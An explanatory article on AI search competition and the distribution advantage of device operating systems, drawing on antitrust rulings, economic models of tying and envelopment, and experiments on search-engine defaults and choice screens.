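# Consumer AI search and the distribution advantage of device platforms

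## What are AI search and operating-system control?

AI search services answer questions in text written by a language model (software trained to predict and produce text), usually drawing on material retrieved from the web. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode all work this way. Operating-system control is the power of the company that makes a device's basic software to decide which services come built in, which one is the default, and which may use the data on the device. Apple has this power over the iPhone, Microsoft over Windows, and Google over Android phones, though Google shares some of it.

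Operating-system control affects AI search because the company that makes a phone's operating system has usually chosen in advance which service answers the user's questions. People disagree about whether this is enough to make a device maker, especially Apple, a serious competitor in search. Much of the disagreement is about what a search service consists of and which parts a phone company already has.

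### From a query to a page of links

A general search engine takes any kind of query. *Market or Markets?* (Hu, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with specialised or "vertical" engines, such as the search boxes on shopping and travel sites. These cover one category and cannot send a user to an arbitrary website because they have no index of the whole web.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia explained how search works in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), which found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A program called a crawler starts from a list of websites, reads their pages, follows the links to further pages and repeats the process there. Websites keep changing, so the crawling never ends. The search company organises the pages it collects into a web index, a stored and constantly refreshed copy of web pages. A page that is missing from the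 index cannot appear in search results, however good it is.

In an example from the court's opinion, a user searches for "vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with pets". The search engine first interprets the query by correcting any misspelling, adding synonyms, and working out that the user wants a vacuum cleaner. Google's index covers hundreds of billions of the trillions of information sources in existence. Google retrieves tens of thousands of these for the query, scores several hundred more closely, and places about ten at the top of the results page. Users' past behaviour strongly affects these scores. Navboost, one of Google's ranking systems, learns from 13 months of users' clicks, and Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect that many.

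Advertising pays for all this. When a query suggests that the user might buy something, sellers bid in a split-second auction for a place on the results page. Only about a fifth of Google's queries are commercial, and Google doesn't try to sell advertisements against the rest. That fifth still brought Google's search business $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's*.

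### From a question to a composed answer

An AI search service can answer the vacuum cleaner question using only what its language model learned in training. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) explains that the model predicts the most likely next token (a short word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and repeats this until the answer is complete. But a model trained last year has no information about this month's prices or a vacuum cleaner released last week, so the service usually adds a retrieval step, which works roughly as follows.

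1. The model turns the user's words into one or more search queries, perhaps one for compact vacuum cleaners and another for tests on pet hair.
2. The service sends these queries to a web index, which returns ranked pages much as it would for a person.
3. Software extracts the useful passages and places them in the model's input, next to the original question.
4. The model composes an answer from the passages and its training, often with links to the pages it drew on.

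Ehsan notes that ChatGPT looks things up on the web for many prompts even when the user hasn't asked it to, which makes its "searches" hard to count.

AI search mainly changes the last stage of the process. A general search engine lists ten candidate pages and leaves the user to read and compare them, while an AI search service reads the pages itself and gives the user a conclusion. The early stages still have to be done well, because a better model can't make up for retrieving the wrong pages. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive who founded the search engine Neeva, testified in the Google case that click data still helps enormously in picking the most relevant pages, and that AI models do not remove the need for it. He testified in 2023, and language models have improved a lot since, but his point concerns the part of the process before the model starts writing, so it is probably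 less outdated than most statements about AI from that year.

Search engines and chatbots are becoming more alike. In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries above the usual links, and it later added AI Mode, where people type longer questions. In 2025 Mehta still noted some uses of search engines that were rare on chatbots, including navigational queries, such as typing "Amazon" to get to Amazon, and commercial queries, which earn the money. Navigational queries make up nearly 12% of Google's total. OpenAI has since started to sell advertising, at a rate it says is more than $1 billion a year, which is still a tiny amount compared with Google's quarterly figure.

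### A model, an index and a way to reach people

Anyone who wants to offer AI search therefore needs a model, a web index and access to users, but need not own all three. DuckDuckGo, a search engine marketed on privacy, takes most of its results and advertisements from Bing. Yahoo, an early leader in search, had stopped crawling the web by 2009 and has relied on Bing since. Firms can also license models. Apple's new version of its voice assistant, released as Siri AI in September 2026, uses Google's Gemini models under a multi-year deal described in RTÉ's *Apple, Google strike Gemini deal for revamped Siri*.

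A firm that rents a model can avoid much of the capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. That expenditure falls initially on the firm that trains the model or maintains the index. Someone still has to pay the inference cost, which is the cost of computing the model's answer each time a user asks a question.

Fewer companies have web indexes than AI models. At the time of the 2024 ruling, only Google and Microsoft kept full web indexes that produced results for the public. Apple also had an index, whose size was withheld from the published opinion, but it had no plan to build a results page on it. Regulators have been trying to widen the supply. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) also covers a second decision, which requires Google to share search data with rivals,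 including chatbots that offer search, from January 2027.

Access to users is the hardest thing for an outsider to get. Neeva raised the money, built an index and a ranking model, and by 2022 answered about 60% of queries from its own systems, with Bing supplying the rest. But it could not get the major browsers to list it even as an option, and it closed in May 2023. Ramaswamy blamed the lack of regular users, though as a founder he had some reason to prefer that explanation.

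### Access points on a phone

An access point is a place where a user can start a query. A modern phone has quite a few of them:

- the address bar of the browser, which is Safari on an iPhone and usually Chrome on an Android phone;
- the search field on the home screen, which on Android is a widget (a small always-visible panel) and on Apple devices is Spotlight, the search function for the device itself;
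- the assistant, which a user summons with a button or a spoken "wake word" such as "Hey Google";
- gestures that search whatever is on the screen, such as Google's Circle to Search;
- bookmarks, and apps that the user has downloaded, ChatGPT's among them.

A downloaded app is at a large disadvantage to the search bar already on the device, because a person has to know that the app exists, install it, and remember to open it instead of using the bar. The think tank Bruegel (2026) adds that people generally carry and use only one mobile device, so a service that cannot get onto that device cannot reach its owner through another.

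### The four powers of the operating system's owner

The simplest way to use control of an operating system is to preinstall a service. Safari comes on every iPhone, and Google's Gemini assistant comes on certain Android phones. A preinstalled service doesn't have to get people to look for it, which is the stage where most newcomers fail.

The owner can also set defaults, the services that access points use unless the user changes them. The *Consultation* (2026) by the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, separates system defaults, which device makers, mobile networks or browser companies choose at the factory, from chosen defaults, which users pick in the settings or on a choice screen. A choice screen makes users pick a service. Android phones in the European Economic Area have shown one since March 2024 because the law requires it, while Google shows one on many British Android phones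 voluntarily. Mehta declined to order choice screens in the United States. Google pays Apple and others large sums for defaults.

The operating system's owner can also reserve some places for its own service, such as the assistant button, the lock screen, and the microphone that waits for a wake word. Users can't change this in settings. The CMA gives the example of Circle to Search, a gesture that still uses Google even if a British user has chosen another search engine on the choice screen.

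The last power, to grant or refuse access to screen content and personal data, hardly mattered for typed searches but matters a great deal for an assistant. If someone's partner sends a message asking for a flight number, an assistant with permission to read both the message and the booking email can offer the number before anybody searches for it. An app without that permission cannot, even if it has a better model. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) lists 11 Android features of this general kind, including the home button, the wake word, data that other apps store on the phone, and the ability to operate those apps for the user. Several were available almost exclusively to Gemini. For instance, only Google's own services could use "Computer Control", which lets an assistant open a supermarket's app in a background window and fill the basket.

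The EU is now using the Digital Markets Act to limit this fourth power. The Commission's decision of July 2026 gives Google until August 2027 to open nearly all of these features to rival assistants, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Under the same law, Apple instead planned to launch iOS 27 in the EU without Siri AI, according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026).

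### Who holds what

Apple holds all four powers on the iPhone because it makes both the device and the operating system. Google develops Android, but Samsung, Motorola and others build the phones, and they may preinstall their own apps and sell the default positions. Samsung ships its own browser and app store on top of Google's system. OpenAI and Perplexity have no operating system and must bargain for a place on other companies' devices. Mehta records that under Perplexity's deal with Motorola, the app comes preloaded on new phones, but not on the home screen and without a wake word.

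| Firm | Operating system | Search or AI service | What it gets from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iOS, iPadOS, macOS | Siri | Gemini models and Safari's default search engine, both from Google |
| Google | Android | Google Search, Gemini | Default positions on Apple's and Samsung's devices |
| Samsung | Android, from Google | Galaxy AI | Much of Galaxy AI's technology, from Google |
| Microsoft | Windows | Bing, Copilot | OpenAI's technology for Bing's chatbot |
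| OpenAI | None | ChatGPT | An opt-in place within Siri since late 2024 |
| Perplexity | None | Perplexity | Preloading on Motorola phones |

Google supplies AI technology to two of the other five firms, Apple and Samsung. Any new search service would have to take users from Google.

Apple's strength is usually measured by its installed base, the number of its devices in active use. Apple put this at more than 2.5 billion in January 2026 (Apple, 2026) and reported a new high in April without giving a number (Apple, 2026). Someone with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac is counted three times, so Apple has fewer users than devices.

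The most quoted figures for Google's share of general search are the court's: 89.2% of American queries in 2020, and 94.9% on mobile devices. *Search engine market share statistics 2026* (2026), compiled by the marketing agency Searchlab, gives data for October 2026 from the measurement firm StatCounter that put Google at 91.05% worldwide, 96.35% on mobile and 77.93% on desktop computers. These higher figures don't show that Google's share rose, because the court's numbers cover queries in one country, while StatCounter counts visits that search engines send to a network of websites around the world. The method of measurement can change the result considerably. Hu and colleagues recorded the browsing of 926 Americans in late 2020 and found that Google had only 71.8% of their searches, compared with the court's 84% for desktop. Both the court and StatCounter found Google's share to be highest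 on mobile, where the operating system's owner also has most control.

All of these shares exclude chatbots. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said in November 2026 that search-like queries on ChatGPT had reached about a fifth of Google's volume. Fry gave no Google figure, period or region, and the outside estimates that Ehsan collects are lower, at 12% from the search-data company Ahrefs and 7.5% from its competitor seoClarity. Even the lowest estimate would probably put ChatGPT ahead of Bing, which sends websites about 5% as many visitors as Google. Bing has been the default on Windows for years, while ChatGPT has no operating system.

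## What is the argument for a fast entry through the device?

Apple can add a service to most of its devices overnight, while a newcomer such as Perplexity has to win users one at a time. People who expect Apple to quickly become a serious search competitor start their argument from this difference.

1. The owner of an operating system can reach all of its devices with a software update.
2. Most people use the service that is built in, provided that it works well enough.
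3. AI models are becoming interchangeable, so the owner can rent a good one instead of training its own.
4. The owner can therefore gain a large search audience in a short time, without building data centres.

The first two premises also apply to Google on Android and Microsoft on Windows. Apple is the clearest test of the argument because it has no public search engine and spends far less on data centres than they do.

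### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

Ioannou (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument in *While big tech burns cash on AI, Apple waits*. Ioannou, who teaches strategy at London Business School, thinks the leading AI models are turning into a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly on price because every seller's version is about as good. When one company adds an ability, its competitors follow within months, and no company leads the benchmarks (standard tests of models) for long. Prices are also falling fast, and Anthropic had recently cut its prices by 67% and Google by 70–80%. If this continues, the company that has the customers gains the most, and Apple can buy whichever model is best at the time.

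Dubach (2026), in *Apple's AI Bet*, puts more weight on the first premise. Apple can send new AI features to more than 2.3 billion devices, where "they just appear", and a better model alone doesn't give a company that kind of access. Dubach also sees a risk to the strategy because Siri might not work well.

Both wrote before Apple released Siri AI, and neither predicted that Apple would take searches from Google. Ioannou thinks Apple's opportunity is "almost certainly not to build a better chatbot", and expects the company to spread AI through products such as Mail, Photos and AirPods, where users would hardly notice it. Extending this argument to search requires the further assumption that people who find AI useful on their phones will also ask it the general questions they now type into Google or ChatGPT.

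Analysts disagree about whether Apple needs a fast entry. EMARKETER's *Apple's new Siri AI aims to dominate personal assistant market* (2026) presents the new Siri as a direct competitor to ChatGPT because of Apple's devices and the personal data stored on them. But the article also quotes EMARKETER analyst Gadjo Sevilla, who said that "Apple is not competing in that space" and was instead adding personalised features for its users. In *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026), Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum Group says that Apple's user base and distribution allow it to be patient, yet calls 2026 a "make-or-break year" for the company. Kahn and Nolan worry that Apple keeps needing partners, first OpenAI and then Google. But they also point out that Apple grew without ever building a search engine, which is a good reason to doubt that it needs to compete in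 search at all.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Falling prices don't prove that models are becoming interchangeable, because prices also fall when a technology improves quickly and one or two firms stay ahead. Apple evidently thought the models differed, since it said it chose Google's "after careful consideration" as "the most capable foundation" for its own. And Apple, with more than $130 billion in cash, apparently still had no model of its own that was good enough for the new Siri in January 2026. But renting can work even if the models differ, as long as a few good suppliers want the renter's business, and Apple had at least two. Ioannou concedes that if the model companies build a lasting lead, Apple could become permanently dependent on them. This would be especially awkward in search, because Apple's supplier is Google.

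### Who profits from an invention

The idea that customers can be worth more than technology long predates AI chatbots. Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, set out to explain why firms that invent something often earn less from it than their imitators and partners. An invention makes money only when combined with what Teece called complementary assets, such as factories and sales channels. If patents or secrecy protect the invention well, the inventor has time to buy or hire these assets and can keep most of the profit. But when the invention is easy to copy, the owners of the assets do best, because many firms will have the invention and few will have the assets.

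In AI search, the model is the invention, and the phone's search bar and assistant button are complementary assets. The theory implies an advantage for Apple if models are easy to copy, which is the third premise. The advantage also depends on timing, because complementary assets matter most after an industry has settled on a standard design and firms compete on price and scale. Before then, firms that stay close to their users and can try out new versions cheaply have the advantage. AI search has probably not settled yet. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Google's chief executive said the company had only recently merged AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience (Pichai, 2026).

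Teece's theory is about which firm profits, and that need not be the firm that answers users' questions. The owner of a complementary asset can charge others to use it. Apple already does this with Google, which pays it a share of search advertising revenue to be the default in Safari. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect Apple to make money from AI search, but weaker reason to expect it to run a search service.

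### Adding a rival's product to your own

*Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2007 working paper, revised 2010) deals with entry more directly. It studies platforms, which are products that connect users with each other or with suppliers, as a games console connects players with developers. Established platforms are hard to displace because they become more valuable as more people use them (network effects) and because switching takes money or effort. A newcomer therefore normally needs a far better product. A firm from a neighbouring market can instead enter through envelopment, by adding the incumbent's function to a product that the same people already use.

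The main example is streaming media. RealNetworks had more than 90% of that market in 1998. Microsoft built its own media player into Windows and added the matching server software to Windows NT at no extra cost. Microsoft's player had no major advantage over Real's, but most of Real's users also used Windows, and Real quickly lost its share.

A simplified version of their model shows how a bundle can do this. Suppose that people value each of two products at anything between $0 and $100, independently of each other, and that a different monopolist sells each one. Each firm charges $50 and sells to half of the people. Now the first firm makes an equally good copy of the second product and sells the two only as a $100 bundle. The second firm still charges $50 but keeps only the people who value its product at more than $50 and the first firm's at less than $50. Its sales fall from half of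 the people to a quarter.

This model fits AI search badly. Its buyers take the bundle partly to avoid paying twice, but most people use AI search for free and can use both Siri and ChatGPT on the same phone. An iPhone owner who prefers ChatGPT loses only the few seconds it takes to open the app. Envelopment in search would have to work through convenience and habit, which the model omits.

Eisenmann and colleagues also list 42 attempts at envelopment. In 4 of them the attacker largely or fully displaced its target. In 30 the attacker entered the market but the target kept its position, and in the other 8 the entry failed or was going badly. Five of those eight were Google's, including Google Video against YouTube and Orkut against Facebook, even though Google already had an enormous audience. Eisenmann and colleagues collected the cases to develop a theory rather than to draw a fair sample,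 so the proportions are only a rough guide. Still, the list suggests that Apple would be much more likely to join Google in the search market than to displace it.

Enveloping a complementary product works best when the two products have nearly the same users. Nearly every iPhone owner searches the web, but many of Google's users have no Apple device, so Google would keep them even if Apple won over every iPhone owner. Google can also respond with its own bundle, since it already builds Gemini into Android. Eisenmann and colleagues warn that competition between two bundles can be exceptionally fierce.

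### Is it worth taking over search?

A firm ties two of its products when it sells one only to buyers who also take the other. American courts long believed that tying let a monopolist extend its power into a second market. Economists and lawyers associated with the University of Chicago objected that the monopolist can collect only one monopoly profit, however it divides the price between the two products.

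Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, quotes an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a computation that needs one second of computer time and ten punch cards. Punch cards cost 1 cent each on the open market, so the computer's owner can charge 90 cents for the second. If the owner makes the customer buy the owner's cards at 10 cents each, the cards come to $1 and the computer time has to be free, so the owner gains nothing. By the same logic, Apple would gain nothing by forcing its own search service on iPhone buyers. If the service were worse than Google's, people would pay less for the phone, and Apple would do better to let Google in and charge for access.

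Whinston showed that this objection depends mainly on the assumption that the second market is competitive and has no economies of scale. If a rival there has high fixed costs, tying can take away so many of its sales that it can't cover those costs and has to close, which leaves the monopolist with less competition. In the simplest version of Whinston's model, the tie benefits the monopolist only if it commits to the tie in advance, for example through the design of the product.

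For products that people use together, such as computers and punch cards, Posner's conclusion holds even with economies of scale if nobody can use the second product without the monopolist's. The monopolist then benefits from strong competition in the second market, because it sells more of its own product. The conclusion can fail if there is an inferior substitute for the monopolist's product, or if the second product has other uses.

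The objection seems to fail for search, because crawling the web and keeping an index cost a lot however few users a company has, and people search on Android phones and PCs as well as on iPhones. A tie could therefore be profitable for Apple. But it would work by depriving a rival of users, and Apple can't do that to Google, which has Android and most desktop searches. Apple could more easily do it to a small company like the failed search engine Neeva, so tying by device makers is more likely to keep small search companies out than to weaken Google.

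*Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025) shows that a firm can win the second market with a worse product, even if it makes no commitment in advance and its rival stays in business. (Whinston testified for the US government in its search case against Google.) The paper's example has two customers, and numbers make it easier to follow.

- Anna values a firm's monopoly product at $15 and Ben values it at $10. The firm charges $10 and sells to both, earning $20.
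- In a second market, the firm's product is worth $3 to each of them and a rival's is worth $4. Either product is worth $2 more if both customers choose it. When the firm sells its products separately, both customers choose the rival's better one.
- The firm now offers its two products only as a bundle, for $10.50. Even if Ben refuses, Anna gets $15 + $3 − $10.50 = $7.50 of value from it. The rival can offer Anna at most $4 + $2 = $6, and only by giving its product away, so Anna takes the bundle.
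- Ben can work out what Anna will do. The bundle gives Ben $10 + $3 + $2 − $10.50 = $4.50, against $4 from a free rival product that Anna isn't using. Ben takes the bundle too, and the firm earns $21.

Choi and colleagues call customers like Anna a "quasi-installed base" because their loyalty to the first product guarantees users for the second. They apply the theory to Google's contracts, which required phone makers to preinstall Google Search to get Google's app store. In search, the network effect is that results improve as a search engine receives more queries.

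The advantage shrinks when people can use both products. In the model it equals (1 − μ)β, where β is the strength of the network effect and μ is the share of customers who can use both at no cost. If everyone can, the advantage is zero. ChatGPT is free to install on an iPhone, so μ is probably high for AI search, although someone who never installs a second app behaves like a customer with only one option.

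*The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) shows that a monopolist can use tying to preserve its present monopoly as well as to extend it into a newly emerging market. Apple has some reason to worry about its position. Kahn and Nolan report that OpenAI is developing its own device, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, regards Apple as its main long-term rival. If people come to do most things through ChatGPT, they may care less about which phone it runs on. Apple could therefore want a good built-in assistant even if it never earned anything from search. But such an assistant could keep people on the iPhone without taking many queries from Google.

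### How many queries could an update bring?

None of these theories gives a number. For a rough estimate, one can multiply five factors:

daily queries = devices × share eligible × share who try it × share who stay × queries per user per day

The number of devices is the only factor with a published figure. It was still above 2.5 billion in November 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion active devices gives Apple Services a massive audience* (2026). The other values in this table are illustrative assumptions.

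| Factor | Value | Running result | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active devices | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion devices | Past sales of hardware |
| Share eligible | 40% | 1 billion devices | The device's age, its language, the law, and Apple's decisions |
| Share who try it | 30% | 300 million users | Placement and defaults |
| Share who stay | 50% | 150 million users | Quality of the answers |
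| Queries per user per day | 2 | 300 million queries | Quality and habit |

Google says on Think with Google, its site for advertisers, that it handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. The 300 million queries in the example would be about 2% of that daily figure. At ten queries per user per day, the total would be 1.5 billion, or about 11%, which is close to the outside estimates of ChatGPT's search-like queries.

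Both percentages are probably a little too high. Google published the five-trillion figure in 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*, and its search volume has grown since. Pichai said in October 2026 that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google's earnings remarks also don't make clear whether each follow-up question in AI Mode counts as a separate query, according to the technology site Gadget Hacks.

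The formula also counts each device as one person. Kahn and Nolan put the number of iPhone users at about 1.5 billion. Replacing 2.5 billion with that figure in the example gives 180 million queries a day, or 1.3% of Google's volume. The actual number of people is probably somewhat higher, since some Mac and iPad owners have no iPhone.

Control of the operating system mostly affects the second and third factors. Apple decides which devices get the service, within the limits of their hardware and the law, and it can put the service where people will come across it. It has much less influence over whether they return. If every device were eligible and every owner tried the service, but only 5% kept using it, at two queries a day, the total would be 250 million queries, fewer than in the original example. Eligibility and trial also can't exceed 100%, but queries per user can keep growing. ChatGPT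 has become large through the last two factors, with very little help from any operating system.

Siri's existing use suggests that the example is plausible. Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, about one for every active device, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026). Many of these are commands, such as setting a timer or calling someone, that would never have gone to a search engine. But if only 12% of all requests were general questions, they would add up to 300 million a day. People already know that Siri exists, but they would need to start trusting it with questions they now take elsewhere.

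### What counts as a contender, and what counts as quick

A search contender here means a service that takes a measurable share of general queries from Google Search or ChatGPT and keeps it. "Quickly" means within about three years of launch, which for Siri AI would be by about September 2029.

General queries are questions that a person could have put to any search service. A request that Siri answers from a user's own email doesn't count, because it doesn't replace a search on Google or ChatGPT. A service "takes" a query only if the person would otherwise have asked a rival. New AI services can lead people to ask more questions in total, and Pichai says that AI Mode has added to the number of Google searches. Siri AI could likewise answer hundreds of millions of new questions a day while Google's volume stayed the same. The best evidence of a contender would be that people who start using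 it search less on Google or ChatGPT than similar people who don't.

The share must also be large enough for outsiders to detect. Estimates of ChatGPT's search-like queries differ by more than ten percentage points, so differences between methods could easily hide a service with 1% or 2% of Google's volume. The share has to last, because many people will try a new button once or twice after an update. Three years is long enough for the novelty to wear off and for Apple to improve the service in several annual releases. It is also short enough to exclude a slow gain over a decade, which would be weak evidence of the advantage of a software update.

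A count of devices reached meets neither definition. It doesn't measure queries, so it can't show that anyone has switched from Google or ChatGPT. It also can't show how quickly people take up a service, because an update delivers popular and unpopular services at the same speed. If Apple made Siri AI available on a billion devices in one day, the count would be a billion even if none of their owners asked it a question.

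## How much use does a default position win?

The argument for a fast entry assumes that most people use whatever service is built in if it works well enough. Researchers and browser companies have tested this assumption with search engines. When they changed the default on desktop computers from Google to a rival, the rival usually kept between a sixth and a half of the searches. Nearly all Google users stayed with Google when they were only asked to choose.

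### An experiment with Google and Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. In spring 2024 they recruited Americans who used Chrome or Edge on a desktop or laptop through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for the next two months. The researchers then removed people who searched very little, whose answers didn't match their records, or who dropped out. That left 1,461 people, 96% of whom used Google for most of their searches.

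The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to a control group, whose habits hardly changed, or to one of three treatments:

- The forced-choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then followed instructions for setting it.
- The two-day group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody told them to change back afterwards.
- The two-week group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then had to choose a default, just as the forced-choice group had done.

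Only 1.2% of the Google users in the forced-choice group switched to Bing. If people mainly used Google because they had never thought about it, or because changing a setting is a nuisance, many more should have switched.

In the two-week group, 58% of people offered $10 switched to Bing, and 33% of those who switched kept it when the money stopped and they had to choose. People who accept such an offer probably dislike Bing less than those who refuse, so comparing whole groups is fairer. At the end of the experiment, Bing had 22% of searches in the two-week group, including people who refused the money, compared with 2.5% in the forced-choice group. Both groups had faced the same choice, but many people in the two-week group had used Bing before making it.

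In the two-day group, 81% took the $10. Among those who kept to the agreement, Bing's share of searches was 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. For the whole group, Bing's share was 50% after one week and settled at about 40% after four weeks. The 40% figure is a better guide to what happens when a company changes everyone's default, because that change also applies to people who object.

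The size of the payment mattered less than one might expect. A $1 payment gave Bing 31% of searches during the two weeks, while $25 gave it 74%. Many people evidently hardly care which search engine they use, though a sizeable minority care a lot.

### Why people stayed with Bing

Allcott and colleagues asked people who had kept Bing why they had done so, and allowed more than one reason. In the two-week group, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. In the two-day group, 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

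Search engines seem to be what economists call experience goods, products whose quality people learn only by using them. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), Google users in the $10 two-week group initially gave an average rating of −1.4. Two weeks of using Bing closed about a third of the gap. Their rating of the two companies' AI chat features rose from −0.3 to about 0.3, so they ended up slightly preferring Bing's.

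For half of the Google users offered $10 for two weeks, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, putting the worst links at the top. People clicked the top link much less often and rated Bing's links lower. But their ratings were only slightly worse than the ones Google users had given before trying Bing, so Google users had expected Bing to be almost as bad as it was with its results reversed.

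The reversed results reduced Bing's later share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, though the true loss could be anywhere from zero to about 9 points. People may therefore tolerate a moderately worse product once they have started using it. The experiment didn't test a product that often fails completely, so it would be risky to assume people would tolerate that too.

Allcott and colleagues also paid Bing users to try Google for two weeks. Afterwards Google had 16% of this group's searches, no more than the 18% it had among Bing users who only had to choose a search engine. Bing users apparently already knew what Google was like, and a trial does little for a product unless people have underrated it.

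### A model of who switches

Allcott and colleagues built a model to separate these causes and to predict what other policies would do. Each person in the model uses either Google or Bing, starting with the browser's default. Some people never think about the choice. The others compare the two search engines and switch if the rival seems better by more than the cost of changing the setting. When Google is the default, Bing's share is:

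Bing's share = (1 − φ) × S(believed quality gap − switching cost)

Here φ is the proportion of people who never pay attention. S gives the proportion of the others who would prefer Bing, allowing for differences in taste. Comparing the groups in the experiment provides the numbers:

| Part of the model | Comparison that reveals it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | Forced-choice group and control group | Less than one cent per two weeks |
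| Beliefs about quality | Choices of the forced-choice group | The median Chrome user would need $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks |
| Learning from experience | Two-week group and forced-choice group, after the payments end | The $3.20 falls to $2.99 |
| Permanent inattention | Two-day group and two-week group, in the long run | 34% of people |

A change of only 21 cents has a large effect because so many people are nearly indifferent. In the model, the share of attentive Chrome users who choose Bing rises from 2.7% before they try it to 18% afterwards.

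If Bing became the default on every browser, its share among Chrome users would be:

0.34 + (0.66 × 0.18) ≈ 0.46

The inattentive 34% would stay with Bing because it was the default, and 18% of the rest would stay because they liked it. Inattention would account for about three-quarters of Bing's share on Chrome. Across all browsers, Bing's share would rise by 39 percentage points, to half of the market. Consumers would lose an average of $73 a year each, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never get around to switching back.

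A choice screen on Chrome would give Bing only 1.3 points. But if Bing were the default for two weeks and people then had to choose, it would gain about 15 points, with almost no harm to consumers. For a company that wants to keep the users it takes from Google, 15 points is a more cautious estimate than 39, because it counts only people who still want the product when they have to choose.

*The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* makes another argument against choice screens, which is that they can deprive the weaker company of the queries it needs to improve its results. Using Bing's records, Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to all of Google's data would raise the share of searches in which people click Bing's top result from 23.5% to only 24.8%. They consider this estimate more speculative than their other results. It may also understate the benefit to a newcomer,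 because each doubling of the data brings about the same improvement, and a company with few queries can double them much more easily than Bing can.

The 39-point prediction calls for some caution. In the model, the inattentive third stay with Bing indefinitely, but the experiment lasted only two months. The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than the average American adult. They had also agreed to the change and had just learned how to make it, so they could undo it more easily than someone whose browser changed without warning. This suggests that an imposed default could hold people for longer. The study also compared only two search engines, both of which had been improving for well over a decade.

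Three of the researchers, Allcott, Castillo and Musolff, used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth, Gentzkow, has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a Microsoft-funded research network. Microsoft also supplied Bing's data but had no right to review the paper, according to the researchers' summary for ProMarket. The researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting any data, which left them less room to pick convenient results.

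### Choice screens need a rival that people want

Governments have tried to weaken Google's defaults on Android phones, with very different results. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, estimate that the changes reduced Google's market share by less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), but by more than 10 points in both Russia and Turkey. They compared market share trends in each place with those in countries that made no such change.

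Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) explain in the working-paper version how the three interventions differed. Russia gave all Android users a choice between Google, Mail.ru and Yandex, a Russian search engine that was already popular. The European choice screen appeared only when people set up a new phone, so most Android owners didn't see it at first. Turkey had no choice screen. Its competition authority made Google change its contracts to let phone makers negotiate a different default, and Yandex was willing to invest in winning those deals.

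In the working paper's simulation, putting the European screen on every Android phone would have reduced Google's share by only about 3 points. This is broadly consistent with the American experiment, in which 1.2% of Google users moved to Bing. Most people who have to choose pick the name they know, which in most of Europe is Google.

The design of the screen matters as well. Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective?* (2023) reports an experiment in which well-designed screens made it easier for people to set the browser they preferred. Mozilla warned that the effect would be weaker if the operating system's owner listed its own browser first. Mozilla isn't neutral, since it makes the Firefox browser and would benefit from good choice screens.

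Yandex did well because many Russians already wanted to use it. A phone company starting a search service would have no such reputation in search, so it would have to rely on being the default, at least at first.

### When Firefox changed its default

In 2014 Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as the default search engine in Firefox, after Yahoo agreed to pay at least $375 million a year for the position. The opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia includes evidence of what happened to people's searches and the results of several tests Mozilla ran around the same time.

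| Change of default in Firefox | Date | New default's share of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Google to Yahoo, actual change | 2014–2017 | About 30%, up from about 10% |
| Google to Bing, test | 2016 | 42% by the twelfth day, later 20–35% |
| Google to Yahoo, test | 2016 | 16.5% |
| Google to Bing, test | 2017 | 52.3% after 14 days |

Yahoo's gain was immediate and lasted three years. Google won back some searches, but its share never exceeded 70% while Yahoo was the default. The 20-point gain is large, though only about half of what Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for Bing.

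When Mozilla made Google the default again in 2017, Google recovered its old share at Yahoo's expense. Millions of people had used Yahoo during its three years as the default, but apparently few liked it enough to go to the settings and choose it, whereas a third of those who switched had done so with Bing in the American experiment. Yahoo probably hurt its own chances by putting more and more advertisements on its results pages to earn back the guaranteed payments. The worse experience led Mozilla to drop it.

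In its latest test, in 2021 and 2022, Mozilla changed the default from Google to Bing for 0.5% of desktop users. Of these users, 64.5% stayed with Bing, but they accounted for a much smaller share of searches than of users, because the people who switched back to Google searched more. Most of those who left Bing did so on the first day.

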